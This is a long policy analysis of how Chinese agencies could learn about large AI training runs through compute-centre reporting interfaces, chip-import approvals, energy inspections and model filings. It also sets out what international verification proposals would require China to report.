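A centre in Xiamen also reports one headline figure for its AI chips, the "GPU usage rate". The specification defines this as the share of capacity that the centre has allocated, though most readers would take it as a measure of how hard the chips are working. In the specification's example, a pool of 100 PFLOPS with 50 rented out has a usage rate of 50%.

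If the 2,000 PFLOPS in the example belonged to a centre with 2,500 PFLOPS and no other customers, the headline figure would be 80% from the first day of the contract, even if the company spent the first week installing software with every chip idle. Once training began, the rented chips would be busy 90% of the time, which is 72% of the total chip time at the centre. If the chips achieved 40% of their peak speed while busy, the centre would deliver about 29% of its rated speed. The 80%, 72% and 29% figures are all correct, but only the 29% measures how much computing took place.

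The Chinese terms make it easy to mix these up:

| Term | Where it appears | What it measures |
|---|---|---|
| GPU使用率 ("usage rate") | Xiamen, for the whole centre | Share of capacity rented out |
| 算力使用量 ("amount of computing power used") | Xiamen, per customer and day | PFLOPS rented |
| gpu利用率 ("utilisation rate") | Xiamen, per customer and hour | How busy the rented chips are |
| 数据中心利用率 ("data-centre utilisation rate") | The Beijing government's glossary | Racks in use as a share of all racks |

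The specification gives no technical definition of "busy" for the hourly readings, but it must mean actual load, because rented capacity has its own field.

An allocation rate is useful to the operators of a scheduling platform, who need to know how much capacity is left to sell. It is misleading when officials quote it as evidence that expensive chips are being heavily used. The 85% utilisation that Xinhua credited to Beijing's subsidies, for example, could measure either allocation or actual use. A city that sent only its headline rate to the central government would be withholding, perhaps unintentionally, the readings that could indicate a training run.

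### A small city's capacity

Xiamen is an unlikely place for one of China's largest training runs. Its public computing capacity of 2,660 PFLOPS is about 0.12% of the national total for AI in June 2026, and a run of 10^26 FLOP would occupy all of it for about three years at 40% of peak.

The company in the example would have rented three-quarters of the city's public capacity, so officials would hardly need hourly data to notice it. The Siming centre also manages most of the city's capacity. It has more than 2,200 PFLOPS, including resources that it has integrated from elsewhere, according to China Services Info. Officials could probably find out about any large run on public chips in Xiamen by calling the centre's managers.

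The design matters mainly as an example of what a Chinese city considers reasonable to ask of computing centres. The same reporting fields would work just as well in a city with 50 times the capacity, where officials could not know every large customer personally.

### Whether anyone receives the data

It is unclear whether any centre has started sending reports. The document is version 1.0 and leaves the platform's address blank, and its sample program sends data to the programmer's own computer for testing. This is normal for a guide given to outside developers, who would receive the real address and encryption keys separately, so these details don't indicate whether the platform is running or the city has abandoned it.

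Xiamen does not seem to require anyone to connect to the platform. The city's measures for the AI industry, in force from April 2026 to the end of 2027, give the data bureau the job of making computing power more affordable and easier to use, but they do not mention the platform.

The specification also has no provision for passing data on to Fujian province or Beijing, though the city could do so through another system. In a 2024 notice, the General Office of the Xiamen Municipal People's Government called for unified scheduling of public AI computing across platforms, regions and levels of government, which would require some exchange of data. The Siming centre had joined the national computing network by April 2026, but China Services Info did not report what information the centre shares. It might send its readings to a national platform without using the city's interface.

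Fujian must have some link to MIIT's China Computing Platform, because all 31 provinces had joined by September 2026. A regional node in MIIT's newer scheme would also exchange data with the national node. Either route could carry Xiamen's customer records, or only the centres' total capacity and overall usage rates. Officials in Beijing could tell from the totals that Xiamen's centres were well used, but they would need the hourly records to see that one company had kept 2,000 PFLOPS busy for two months.

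### What other places ask for

Xiamen's list of fields is not a reliable guide to what officials elsewhere receive, because Chinese regions are writing their own rules for such platforms. In October 2025, for example, the Sichuan Communications Society issued a standard for scheduling the resources of AI computing centres.

Shanghai's 2026 call for partners is much less detailed. The city's data bureau and telecoms regulator asked only for the type and scale of resources and unspecified other data. They did not mention customers or load, though providers may get a longer list of fields when they connect. Because of its voucher files, Shanghai has better information than Xiamen about subsidised jobs, but it may have less about unsubsidised ones.

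A draft standard from Guangxi, a region in southern China, is more ambitious. *算力监控平台建设技术规范* (2026) covers monitoring platforms and was prepared for a federation of e-commerce companies.

| | Xiamen specification | Guangxi draft |
|---|---|---|
| Date | November 2025 | April 2026 |
| AI chip load | Hourly, per customer | At least once a minute |
| Customer | Name, social credit code, industry | "User information", with no list of fields |
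| Job | None | Type, priority, duration, status |
| Contract | Dates, price, scenario, files | None |
| Reports to higher levels | None | Automatic |

One reading a minute would produce 86,400 readings over 60 days, compared with 1,440 from Xiamen's hourly readings. An official could see short interruptions that disappear in hourly data. The job fields would be even more useful. If a centre recorded a job's type as "training" and its duration as 60 days, the official would no longer have to guess either from the load pattern, though the record would still lack the model's name and size.

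The Guangxi draft also calls for platforms to collect "computing output" (算力输出), which it does not define. If the term means the number of operations the chips perform, this figure would remove the largest uncertainty in the Xiamen calculation, the gap between a busy chip's actual speed and its peak speed. The term could equally mean the capacity a centre makes available to customers, which would add very little.

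Guangxi's proposal is weak evidence of official intentions. It is a working group's discussion draft with no named authors, and the English title on its cover, "Clinical Auxiliary Examination Management Specifications", evidently belongs to another document. Even a finished association standard would be voluntary. But the draft's references include MIIT's January 2026 order on automated monitoring, so the drafters may have expected centres to need such systems to comply with it.

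The draft also has a wider scope than Xiamen's interface. It is meant for computing facilities run by governments, companies and research institutes, and a company could use it to monitor chips it keeps for its own models. In Xiamen, however, every report must label the centre's resource pool as "public".

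## Clusters that companies run for their own models

The largest Chinese training runs probably take place outside these public pools, on own-use clusters, mainly because they need so many chips for so long. ByteDance, which owns TikTok and the popular Chinese chatbot Doubao, has a research team called Seed. It thinks the leading overseas laboratories pre-train their models on nearly 200 trillion tokens, according to Yicai Global's *ByteDance Trains AI Models on Chinese Chips, Shuns Shortcuts*. If a Chinese developer matched that with a model that uses 100 billion parameters for each token, the usual rule gives

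6 × 10^11 × 2 × 10^14 = 1.2 × 10^26 FLOP.

That would keep about 58,000 H100s busy for 60 days at 40% of peak speed. Few providers could have that many matching chips free in one place, and a company that needs them all year has good reason to buy its own.

### Where the leading developers train

Companies that own their chips often rent the building. Everlyn, Patel and Schaabi of the research firm SemiAnalysis mapped more than 1,000 Chinese data centres for *The Chinese AI Infrastructure Boom* (2026). They estimate that ByteDance occupies about a fifth of the country's 24 gigawatts of data-centre capacity, which would be 4.8 gigawatts, and rents nearly all of it. A cluster of 48,000 H100s, which could complete a 10^26 FLOP training run in 60 days, draws about 63 megawatts before cooling, or 1.3% of ByteDance's estimated capacity. These totals are rough, because published estimates of Chinese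 capacity differ by a factor of 15 and SemiAnalysis sells the dataset. But even with a quarter of the estimated capacity, ByteDance could house several such clusters.

Reporting covers ByteDance's chips in more detail than its training sites. According to Yicai Global, the company has pre-trained its Seed-OSS models on Chinese-made chips and sees this as preparation for larger runs on the next generation of Chinese processors. ByteDance also received about 10,000 Nvidia H200 chips in the summer of 2026.

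Tencent, the owner of the messaging app WeChat, trains at least partly on its own machines. Its cloud chief, Dowson Tong, listed the company's computing needs in China Securities Journal's *腾讯汤道生* (2026): multimodal model training, answering users' requests, data labelling and video processing. He said Tencent was trying to use its own capacity more efficiently. One likely training site is its AI computing centre in Shanghai. Alibaba has a large computing campus in the same city, and the AI developer SenseTime has at least two data-centre buildings there. Any of these sites could host training, but their names are not proof that they do.

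It is harder to tell where DeepSeek trains its models. DeepSeek is adapting its software to Huawei's Ascend chips and was among the companies that officials said could buy H200s, but neither fact reveals the location. MiniMax has deployed its latest model on Chinese chips, but it may have trained the model on a different kind.

A developer may also spread the work on a model over several places. Seed estimates that a developer must generate about 1,000 trillion tokens of synthetic text to obtain 100 trillion good ones. Generating a token takes roughly two operations per parameter, so a 100-billion-parameter model would need 2 × 10^26 FLOP to generate them all. That is more than the training run in the example above, and the European Commission would count it towards the total. But a company could generate the text at dozens of small sites instead of in one large cluster, and the load at those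 sites would look much like ordinary chatbot traffic.

Fang Lei, chairman of the computing provider 九章云极, told China Securities Journal that developers can also combine capacity from several providers over fast private lines, using their own systems to divide the work. He said the yearly rent for a line between Jinan and Beijing had fallen in two years from over a million yuan to between 200,000 and 300,000. Fang sells computing power, so he has an interest in making this sound easy. Long distances still slow training. If developers do work this way, only they will see a whole run, because each provider will see just its own part.

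### Training abroad

Chinese companies also use a lot of computing power outside China. Everlyn and colleagues expect the data-centre capacity that the big Chinese internet companies lease abroad to double between 2026 and 2029, to nearly 4 gigawatts. That implies about 2 gigawatts now. The figure excludes the hundreds of thousands of chips these companies rent from Western cloud companies.

A stock-market filing revealed one of these arrangements. Morales (2026) reports in *China's ByteDance gained access to over 2,000 Nvidia B200 chips through Norway* that ByteDance's Singapore subsidiary, Spring (SG), gained access to the chips through a data centre run by the British company Nscale. Spring provided 73% of Nscale's revenue in 2025. Nscale did not directly mention ByteDance in its filings for an American share sale, and a supporting document described Spring only as a significant customer.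 A B200 has a peak speed of about 2.25 PFLOPS at FP16, so 2,000 of them could complete 10^25 FLOP in 64 days at 40% of peak. It is unclear whether ByteDance used them for training.

Larger projects are under way in Thailand and Brazil. Thailand approved a TikTok infrastructure project worth 842 billion baht ($24.8 billion) in 2026, according to Yicai Global's *SE Asian Data Center Boom to Likely Cool as Nvidia Tightens Supply*. ByteDance is also considering a second phase of its data centre at the Brazilian port of Pecém, according to TechNode's *ByteDance reportedly weighs expanding its Brazil data center project* (2026). These sites may mostly serve local TikTok users, but Chen Jingwei, a data-centre expert, told Yicai Global that Chinese internet companies had built in Southeast Asia both to meet local demand and to get round the American ban on exporting advanced chips to China.

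MIIT's monitoring platform does not cover these overseas sites. The Chinese government has other ways to learn of a foreign project, such as its approval rules for outbound investment, but a Singapore subsidiary that rents chips with its foreign revenue may not need approval. Officials could still ask the parent company in Beijing about the project.

The American government may soon have more information about this part of Chinese training than China's registers contain. In November, the US Commerce Department's export-control bureau announced a rule to stop companies from using data centres in third countries to get round its restrictions (BIS, 2026). According to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), exporters need a licence to supply advanced chips to a data centre anywhere in the world if they know that it will provide "significant" computing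 power to a company headquartered in China. The threshold is 12 million units of "total processing performance", which is a chip's peak speed in trillions of operations a second multiplied by the number of bits in the format. An H100 scores about 15,800 units, so roughly 760 of them reach the threshold, and the Norwegian cluster would exceed it six times over.

Data centres that already provide that much computing have until 17 February 2027, 90 days from 19 November 2026, to obtain a licence if they want to continue. The rule exempts commercial recommendation systems, such as those that choose videos for social media users, according to *美, 동남아 데이터센터 정조준…중국 AI 반도체 우회 사용 차단* (박, 2026). Malaysia is considering its own law to oversee data centres and the use of high-end chips.

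The American rule will probably move some training back to China. Nvidia has told partners that it is pausing server shipments to four Southeast Asian countries, and an industry insider told Yicai Global that China would keep building centres with domestic AI servers in 2027. Training runs that return to the mainland take place in buildings on provincial officials' lists.

### What companies disclose to buy Nvidia chips

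Chinese officials can learn about a company's plans before training starts, because the company needs their permission to import the best chips. According to The Straits Times' *China to let AI firms buy Nvidia H200s, Information says* (2026), officials told Alibaba, ByteDance, DeepSeek and others in July that they could buy some H200s if they said how many they needed and why. Feng's *Game-changer?* (2026) cites analysts who thought Beijing wanted to "temporarily ease the training bottleneck" while keeping its goal of technological self-sufficiency.

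The NDRC approves each purchase separately, and ByteDance and Tencent had each received about 10,000 H200s by mid-August, according to Tom's Hardware's *First Nvidia H200 shipments reach China, ByteDance and Tencent take deliveries*, which follows a Financial Times report. In September, MIIT asked ByteDance, Alibaba and others to report their plans to buy another Nvidia chip, the RTX PRO 5500, according to ChinaTechNews.com's *China may let ByteDance, Alibaba buy new Nvidia chips* (2026). In all of these accounts, officials want to know what each company intends to buy, but the accounts rely on unnamed sources, and Reuters could not immediately verify the September one.

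An H200 has the same peak speed as an H100 but more memory. An official who knew how many chips a company had could work out the shortest time it would need to complete a run of a given size. The table assumes that chips run at 40% of their peak FP16 speed.

| Chips | Significance | Time for 10^25 FLOP | Time for 10^26 FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 H200s | Delivered to ByteDance and to Tencent | 29 days | 9.6 months |
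| 100,000 H200s | Most that Washington allows each company | 3 days | 29 days |
| 2,000 B200s | ByteDance's access in Norway | 64 days | 21 months |
| 760 H100s | Threshold in the American rule | 13 months | 10.5 years |

A company's stated reason for buying the chips may be the closest thing to advance notice of a training run that any Chinese agency receives. If ByteDance told the NDRC that it needed 10,000 H200s to train its next language model, officials would know the developer, the purpose and the number of chips, but they would have to guess the start date and the total FLOP. ByteDance could also use the chips for video generation instead.

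The import approvals cover only a small part of the country's computing power. Beijing may allow fewer than 200,000 H200s in total, according to The Straits Times. Their combined speed would be about 198 EFLOPS, or 7.6% of the national AI capacity that MIIT reported for September 2026. Companies do not need import approval for Huawei's chips or for the Nvidia chips they already own. Feng (2026) reports in *ByteDance raises 2026 capex by at least 25% amid AI boom* that ByteDance is giving domestic chips a larger share of its budget, partly to follow Beijing's wishes. This shift will gradually make the import files a less complete record of companies' chips.

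Regulators are also steering buyers towards shipping the chips to Hong Kong, where companies are allowed to use them, according to 信報財經新聞's *中國傳准輝達H200晶片進口 字節騰訊各獲1萬枚*. Beijing is doing this to protect domestic chipmakers. But Hong Kong is not one of the 31 provinces on MIIT's platform, so the policy could put tens of thousands of fast chips outside the ministry's main monitoring system. For now, a shortage of data centres and electricity limits how many chips the city can take.

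### Energy inspections

When a company rents a site, the energy review before construction describes the landlord's project, and the landlord may not yet have found a tenant. Chinese builders routinely finish a 100-megawatt data centre in under a year, according to Everlyn and colleagues. If cooling and other overheads use a fifth as much power as the computing equipment, such a centre could power about 64,000 H100s, more than enough for a 60-day training run of 10^26 FLOP.

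Energy inspections of working data centres reveal much more. They apply whether or not a centre sells computing power, and one of the questions is about AI training. MIIT's *数据中心能效专项监察工作手册* (2024), a manual for inspectors, contains the forms that each centre fills in:

- the operator's name and social credit code
- the business model, with boxes for rack rental, own use, computing services and "other"
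- the kind of work, for which the examples include "AI training", "AI inference" and mixed use
- the number of machines and the share with GPUs
- electricity use for every month of the year, for the whole centre and for the computing equipment alone

Inspectors review the form, visit the site and check the meters and bills. The province then sends MIIT a table listing each centre's business model, kind of work, server types and yearly electricity use. The table can therefore give MIIT a list of centres that say they train AI on their own machines, which the register and the census were not designed to do.

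An official could also use the monthly electricity figures to estimate the most training a site could have done. At 1.3 kilowatts per chip, the 7.02 million H100-hours of a 10^25 FLOP run would consume

7.02 million × 1.3 = 9.1 million kilowatt-hours.

If the run lasted from 1 March to 29 April, it would add about 4.6 million kilowatt-hours to each of the March and April entries. The manual recommends inspecting smaller data centres if they use at least 10 million kilowatt-hours a year. With cooling, the run would use about 11 million, so even a site that did nothing else all year would meet that threshold. Inferring a training run from electricity use is less reliable, because a busy chatbot can use as much electricity as a training run.

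Shanghai's Commission of Economy and Informatisation (上海市经济信息化委) published its 2026 inspection list in August. It names 17 computing facilities for the inspections that follow MIIT's manuals, including two buildings at Tencent's AI computing centre and one at Alibaba's campus. Another 94 facilities with more than 800 standard racks must report whether they complied with energy limits in 2025. These include two more Tencent buildings, another Alibaba building and both SenseTime buildings. The four Tencent buildings are on one campus but file two different kinds of report, so an official who wanted to know whether a single run had used all four would have to combine the reports.

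Eight hundred standard racks can power about 1,540 H100s, which would take 190 days to complete a training run of 10^25 FLOP. Any single site that could finish that run in two months would therefore be well above the threshold.

Company names are a bigger obstacle. The commission lists the Tencent buildings under a company called 上海珑睿信息科技有限公司, and only the name of the facility connects them to Tencent. ByteDance's name does not appear. The company may have no large site in Shanghai, or it may rent space in one of the many buildings owned by landlords such as GDS. On MIIT's form, a landlord would probably tick "rack rental" rather than "own use", even if one developer filled the building with its own chips. The landlord would not have to name the tenant, and might not know what the tenant's chips were doing.

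The information also arrives late. Shanghai's companies had to submit their reports by 11 September 2026. If inspectors use figures for the previous calendar year, as the 2024 manual suggests, a run that ended in April 2025 would first show up more than 16 months later. MIIT wants provinces to inspect all companies in the sector during 2026 and 2027, so some sites won't be inspected until 2027.

### Landlords, investors and the model regulator

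Landlords learn about a large run much sooner. They know who the tenant is and can read the electricity meter every day. If a site's load jumped by 60 megawatts and stayed there for two months, the landlord would notice, though it could not tell training from other steady work. State-owned telecom operators own about a third of national data-centre capacity, according to Everlyn and colleagues, so the landlord is often state-owned. A ministry could ask these operators about their tenants, but they do not normally send customers' meter readings to AI regulators.

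In 2021 a state-owned company with ties to the Cyberspace Administration bought 1% of ByteDance's main Chinese subsidiary and received a seat on its board. A director can ask about plans and budgets, including how much the company spends on chips. But boards rarely discuss individual training jobs, and there is no public sign that this director collects information about them.

The Cyberspace Administration's model filing comes after training. Chinese compliance guides describe an application form with a heading for "training computing resources", along with headings for training data and model design. A developer could probably answer with the type and number of its chips, and it is unclear whether officials also expect the length of the run or its total FLOP. The filing would still connect a named model to the machines used to train it, which no energy form does. Officials who inspect a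 service under the 2023 measures can also require the provider to explain its training data and algorithms and give technical help, but the measures do not list computing power among the subjects to be explained.

### Automated monitoring of the big developers

All of this leaves a gap during training. MIIT might fill it with the automated monitoring of "key computing companies" that it ordered in January 2026. Alibaba, Tencent and ByteDance all sell cloud computing, so they are obvious candidates. DeepSeek sells access to its models rather than to chips, so MIIT may not regard it as a computing company.

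Even if MIIT includes a company, it might connect only the capacity that the company sells, as in its plan for the interconnection nodes. Coverage may be wider, because the automated system runs on the same platform as the yearly register, which includes centres without outside customers. The 2025 census also covered facilities that companies had built and was not limited to those for rent. MIIT therefore probably receives some data on sites that companies run for their own use, but those data may describe the building rather than the load on the chips.

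When ByteDance rents a building, the landlord runs the power and cooling, while ByteDance runs the servers. If MIIT connected only the landlord's system, officials would see data on racks and electricity. To see how busy the chips were, they would need a connection to ByteDance's own software.

| Stage | Source | Who holds it | What it could reveal about an own-use cluster |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | Energy review | NDRC and local officials | Site, planned power use |
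| Before training | Chip-purchase approval | NDRC, sometimes MIIT | Company, number of imported chips, stated purpose |
| During training | Automated monitoring | MIIT | Possibly the site's equipment and load |
| During training | Electricity meter | Landlord or company | Tenant's name and power use |
| After training | Energy inspection | Local inspectors, then MIIT | Kind of work, share of GPU servers, electricity use |
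| After training | Model filing | Cyberspace Administration | Developer, model, some information on computing resources |

Military computing centres are a further gap, since civilian agencies are unlikely to receive data on them.

### Power to ask and routine knowledge

There is a strong case that none of these gaps matters much, because Beijing can ask the companies about their training runs. Very few companies can assemble tens of thousands of fast chips. Tom's Hardware reported that Washington had licensed only about ten Chinese firms to buy H200s by May 2026. A ministry could contact all of them in a day. The companies have the information because their engineers need detailed logs to keep a large run going. Shanghai already collects start times, chip numbers and log files from developers that want a subsidy, so officials know what to request.

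Companies would also have good reason to tell the truth. China Securities Journal reports that Tencent spent 79.2 billion yuan on capital investment in 2025, less than it had planned because it could not buy enough GPUs. A company that short of chips would take a serious risk by lying to the NDRC, which approves its chip purchases. The big developers already follow official wishes on which chips to buy and where to keep them, often at considerable cost. Tencent or Alibaba would be very unlikely to refuse to tell the NDRC how large its latest run was.

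But officials have to know whom to ask, and when. Before 2025, DeepSeek was a small laboratory owned by a hedge fund, and few people would have thought to question it. A ministry that questioned only well-known companies could miss the next such developer. It could also miss a run that a subsidiary carried out in Norway, unless it asked about foreign sites.

Different agencies and landlords hold the records that might lead an official to ask about a large training run. The NDRC has the chip applications, MIIT has the inspection tables, the Cyberspace Administration has the model filings and landlords have the meter readings. The same cluster can appear under a developer's name in one file and a landlord's in another. Agencies could share this information, and MIIT has encouraged local officials to promote data sharing in their energy inspections, but that is for calculating carbon emissions.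 The data administration and MIIT have not publicly reconciled their national totals. None of the infrastructure programmes assigns an office to look for large training runs.

A developer's answer is also less useful if officials can't check it. An official might be able to tell from electricity records that the developer had understated the size of a run, if they knew which building to look at and what else the chips had done that month. Otherwise the official would need the developer's own logs and someone who could interpret them.

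These arguments mostly answer different questions. A ministry could probably find out within days whether Tencent was currently training a very large model. To find out whether anyone in China was doing so, officials would have to contact every plausible company and hope that their list was complete. Public evidence suggests that Beijing has the power to obtain run data from known developers, but there is much less evidence that any agency routinely collects it.

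The annexes to MIIT's January 2026 notice would do most to change that assessment. If they named ByteDance and required hourly data on chip load from the clusters it runs for its own use, officials would have a live signal of large runs at the country's biggest data-centre tenant. Officials would also get early notice of training if the NDRC's form for approving chip purchases asked about the planned model and its size. Evidence of regular exchanges between the NDRC, MIIT and the Cyberspace Administration would weaken the argument about scattered files. The clearest proof of routine oversight would be an instruction that developers report every run above a certain size to a named office.

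## What an international report would ask for and what China could fill in

No published international agreement requires China or any other country to report training runs. Donald Trump and Xi Jinping agreed in Shenzhen in November 2026 that humans should stay in charge of major military AI decisions, but neither government explained how this would work (Udinmwen, 2026, *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*). The EU's AI Act covers Chinese developers that offer their models in Europe, but its duties fall on those companies, so the Chinese government has nothing to file.

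Reports from one government to another exist only as proposals. The UN's Scientific Advisory Board has explored how outsiders might verify how developers train advanced models, according to CADE's *Toward trust and oversight in advanced AI*. Brookings' *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* (2026), a briefing for a July dialogue, suggests that the United States and China, the two countries any agreement would need most, were moving apart.

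### What three proposals would have countries declare

The most detailed form comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a group in Berkeley that wants governments to halt work towards superintelligence. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, drafted a full treaty for a coalition led by the United States and China. Each member would give the coalition's technical body:

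- within 120 days, a register of every cluster with more computing power or memory than 16 H100s, showing its location, the type, number and serial numbers of its chips, and the connections between them
- an updated register at least every 90 days, and two weeks' notice before anyone moves AI chips
- a report before each training run above 10^22 FLOP, with all the training code and data and an estimate of the total FLOP

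American and Chinese inspectors at the site would both have to approve such a run in writing. New runs above 10^24 FLOP would be illegal. Scher and colleagues estimate that DeepSeek-R1 took about 4 × 10^24 FLOP, which is four times their proposed limit but less than half the EU threshold.

They also sketch milder steps that could come first. In one hypothetical stage, the United States and China would exchange confidential annual reports on their most consequential AI systems, covering each system's purpose, abilities and hardware, and the location and capacity of data centres. Each country would also notify the other before training runs above an agreed size. *The Closing Window* (Barnett, 2026), another MIRI paper, recommends that the two countries share the locations of their major data centres so that they could still restrain AI development later if they wanted to.

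*Verifying International Agreements on AI*, a 2025 RAND working paper by Baker, Kulp and colleagues, proposes that any organisation that owns or uses thousands of high-end chips confidentially declare which clusters it owns and what it uses them for. Declarations of use would include the training code, the data and the model itself. Companies would submit these through secure hardware on which a verifier could run agreed tests without copying the contents, so most of this material need never enter a ministry's files. The list of clusters is less sensitive, because a rival could use a stolen model immediately but can do little with the address of a data centre.

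*Verification for International AI Governance* (Harack, Trager and colleagues, 2025), a report from the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, describes building blocks for several possible agreements. One is a registry that gives each AI chip a unique identifier and records its owner and possibly its location. Before a training run, the developer would write a plan listing the data, algorithms, settings and starting point, and would then keep a full transcript of the training. Harack and colleagues think governments cannot verify compliance with rules on data-centre computation today but could after a few years of serious work. They suggest that an incomplete plan, such as one without the algorithms, might still be useful. A government that wants to protect its companies' secrets could accept such a plan more easily.

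*How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) compares eight proposals, including these three. Seven call for a registry of where chips are, and five call for reports on how owners use their computing power. Four call for official approval before training, and only two would make computing providers check who their customers are.

### Three reports and the Chinese records behind them

The requested items fit into three reports: a register of large computing sites, a list of large customers and a notice of each training run above a threshold. The customer list comes from earlier proposals, such as Heim and colleagues' *Governing Through the Cloud* (2024), for cloud companies to help regulators oversee the developers who rent from them.

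In the table, "held nationally" means a central agency has the item, and "held locally" means a province or city has it. "Obtainable by order" means a company or computing centre should have it and officials could ask for it. "Not recorded" means no civilian agency or company is known to keep it.

| Report | Requested item | Chinese record | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sites | Location and operator | MIIT's register | Held nationally |
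| Sites | Number of chips and total capacity | 2025 census | Held nationally, for one date |
| Sites | Chip model | NDRC purchase approvals | Held nationally for newly imported H200s, otherwise obtainable by order |
| Sites | Serial numbers and connections between chips | Owners' inventories | Obtainable by order |
| Sites | Owner of the chips in a rented building | Landlord's lease | Obtainable by order |
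| Sites | Military centres | None in civilian files | Not recorded |
| Customers | Name, capacity rented and dates | Compute voucher files | Held locally for subsidised users, otherwise obtainable by order |
| Customers | Load of the whole centre | National Data Administration's platform | Held nationally, for connected centres |
| Customers | Load of each customer | Centres' logs | Obtainable by order |
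| Customers | User behind a reseller or subsidiary | Resellers' contracts, company ownership records | Obtainable by order |
| Runs | Developer and model | Cyberspace Administration's model filings | Held nationally, after training and for public services |
| Runs | Start, length and number of chips | Shanghai's job tables | Held locally for subsidised jobs, otherwise obtainable by order |
| Runs | Estimate of total FLOP before the start | Developers' plans | Obtainable by order |
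| Runs | Training code and data | Developers' files | Obtainable by order |
| Runs | One identifier for all parts of a run | None | Not recorded |

China could fill in most of a basic site register today, but some of the figures would be old. Companies update MIIT's register once a year, and the census describes a single night in March 2025. A new count need not take long, since Shanghai gave companies five days to answer the census and Scher and colleagues allow 120 days for the first register. The automated monitoring that MIIT ordered in January 2026 could then keep the count current if its indicators include chips.

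Small clusters would be missing from MIIT's register, which starts at 100 standard racks. Sixteen H100s and their share of the servers draw about 21 kilowatts, equivalent to roughly eight standard racks, so a site with between 16 and about 190 H100s could be absent. This matters little for very large runs. Scher and colleagues would start with the biggest clusters, those above 10,000 H100s on the first day and those above 1,000 by the tenth, and the Chinese register should already contain the civilian sites for both stages.

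Details of the chips are patchier. The census covered the number of chips and the domestic share, which don't distinguish an old Huawei chip from a new one. Xiamen's interface has fields for each card's model and identifier, but it is unclear whether any centre fills them in. Owners need inventories for repairs and warranties, so they could probably supply serial numbers. They also know how their chips are connected, which determines whether 10,000 chips in one building can work together on a single run or only as ten separate clusters. MIIT's published network indicators cover the links between centres, not the connections between chips within a centre.

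For a rented building, the register may list the landlord as the operator, and officials would need the lease to find out whose chips are inside. Military centres are a more serious omission, because Scher and colleagues want every large cluster in the country on the register, including sensitive ones.

Officials learn customers' names mainly from voucher applications, which are held in city and provincial offices. They may learn some others from orders placed through MIIT's interconnection nodes. If a developer's contract with a computing centre is unsubsidised, normally only the two companies have it. The data administration would need a connected centre's logs to work out each customer's share of the load, and a reseller's contracts to identify the users it sells to.

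A customer list would also omit companies that train on their own chips. MIIT's energy inspections partly fill this gap, though sometimes more than a year late.

Timing is the main problem with the run notice. Scher and colleagues want it before training starts, but Shanghai's job tables and the Cyberspace Administration's model filings usually arrive afterwards. Developers could estimate the total FLOP in advance, because they need that figure to book chips and set a budget. They also have the code and data, though the 2023 measures on generative AI do not entitle officials to copies before each run.

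A company's training run abroad could go unreported. Under the MIRI draft, each country registers the clusters on its territory and reports runs by any entity within its jurisdiction. If ByteDance's Singapore subsidiary trained a model in Norway, Norway would register the cluster. But Norway, Singapore and China could each expect another government to report the run.

### Converting between chips and number formats

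Scher and colleagues measure clusters in H100-equivalents, while Chinese records use PFLOPS. One H100-equivalent is 989 trillion FP16 operations a second, so

H100-equivalents = PFLOPS at FP16 ÷ 0.989.

A centre listed at 4,820P has about 4,870 H100-equivalents. MIIT's national total for September 2026, 2,592 EFLOPS, is about 2.62 million.

The next table applies the same conversion to individual chips. The last column assumes they all reach 40% of peak speed, which overstates the speed of any chip with weaker software or slower connections.

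| Chip | FP16 speed (trillion operations a second) | H100-equivalents | Chips for 10^25 FLOP in 60 days |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia A100 | 312 | 0.32 | 15,500 |
| Huawei Ascend 910C | about 780 | 0.79 | 6,200 |
| Nvidia H100 or H200 | 989 | 1 | 4,900 |
| Nvidia B200 | about 2,250 | 2.3 | 2,100 |

The conversion goes wrong if a centre leaves out the number format. A listing of 9,640P means about 9,750 H100-equivalents at FP16 but half as many at FP8. Scher and colleagues deal with this by also defining the unit in "total processing performance", the measure in the American export rules. An H100's score is the same in both formats because it runs twice as fast in FP8 with half as many bits per number.

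Whether a cluster belongs on the register depends on its memory as well as its speed. An H200 has 141 gigabytes of memory, compared with 80 for the H100 in the draft. Ten H200s would therefore exceed the memory limit of 1,280 gigabytes, although they are only as fast as ten H100s.

Counting the operations in a run also requires a rule for different number formats. Scher and colleagues would count either the actual number of operations or the FP16 equivalent, whichever is higher. A run of 10^25 operations in FP8 would still count as 10^25, even though it equals only 5 × 10^24 in FP16. If equivalence follows the number of bits, the same number of operations in the 32-bit format FP32 would count as 2 × 10^25. Under the EU's method, both runs would count as 10^25. A notice must therefore state the number format used in the run as well as the speed of the chips.

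### The smallest changes that would produce run data

China could start collecting data on training runs without a new monitoring system. Five additions to existing records would be enough for a basic notice, though some need more legal authority than others.

| Change | Smallest useful version | Legal step |
|---|---|---|
| Threshold | A notice before any run expected to exceed 10^24 FLOP | Ministry notice |
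| Run identifier | A number from the developer that every centre repeats in its records | Ministry notice |
| Common unit | Chip model, number of chips and number format, which officials convert with one published table | Ministry notice |
| Duty on own-use clusters | Reports from any company that controls more than 1,000 H100-equivalents, owned or leased | Ministry notice for a trial; a law or State Council regulation for a firm duty |
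| One agency | An office that receives the notices and can search the other files | Joint notice to share files; State Council decision for a permanent mandate |

The threshold determines how many notices the office would receive. At 40% of peak speed, all of China's AI chips together could complete a run of 10^22 FLOP in about ten seconds. If developers used 1% of that capacity for runs exactly at the threshold, they would file about 33,000 notices a year with a threshold of 10^22 FLOP, 330 with 10^24 and 33 with 10^25. A threshold of 10^24 would have caught DeepSeek-R1, which 10^25 would have missed, and a small office could read 330 notices a year.

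No single computing threshold will work for long. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (2025), a review of treaty proposals, describes thresholds as an "initial filter" for risky models and finds that the proposals generally set them lower than existing laws do. Barnett cites estimates that better algorithms cut the computing needed for a given ability by a factor of 3 to 60 every year. The ministry would therefore need to be able to lower the threshold without restarting the legal process.

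An international report would also have to specify how to count compute. The sample job in Shanghai's voucher template is above MIRI's threshold of 10^22 FLOP if compute is calculated from chips and running time, but below it if calculated from parameters and tokens.

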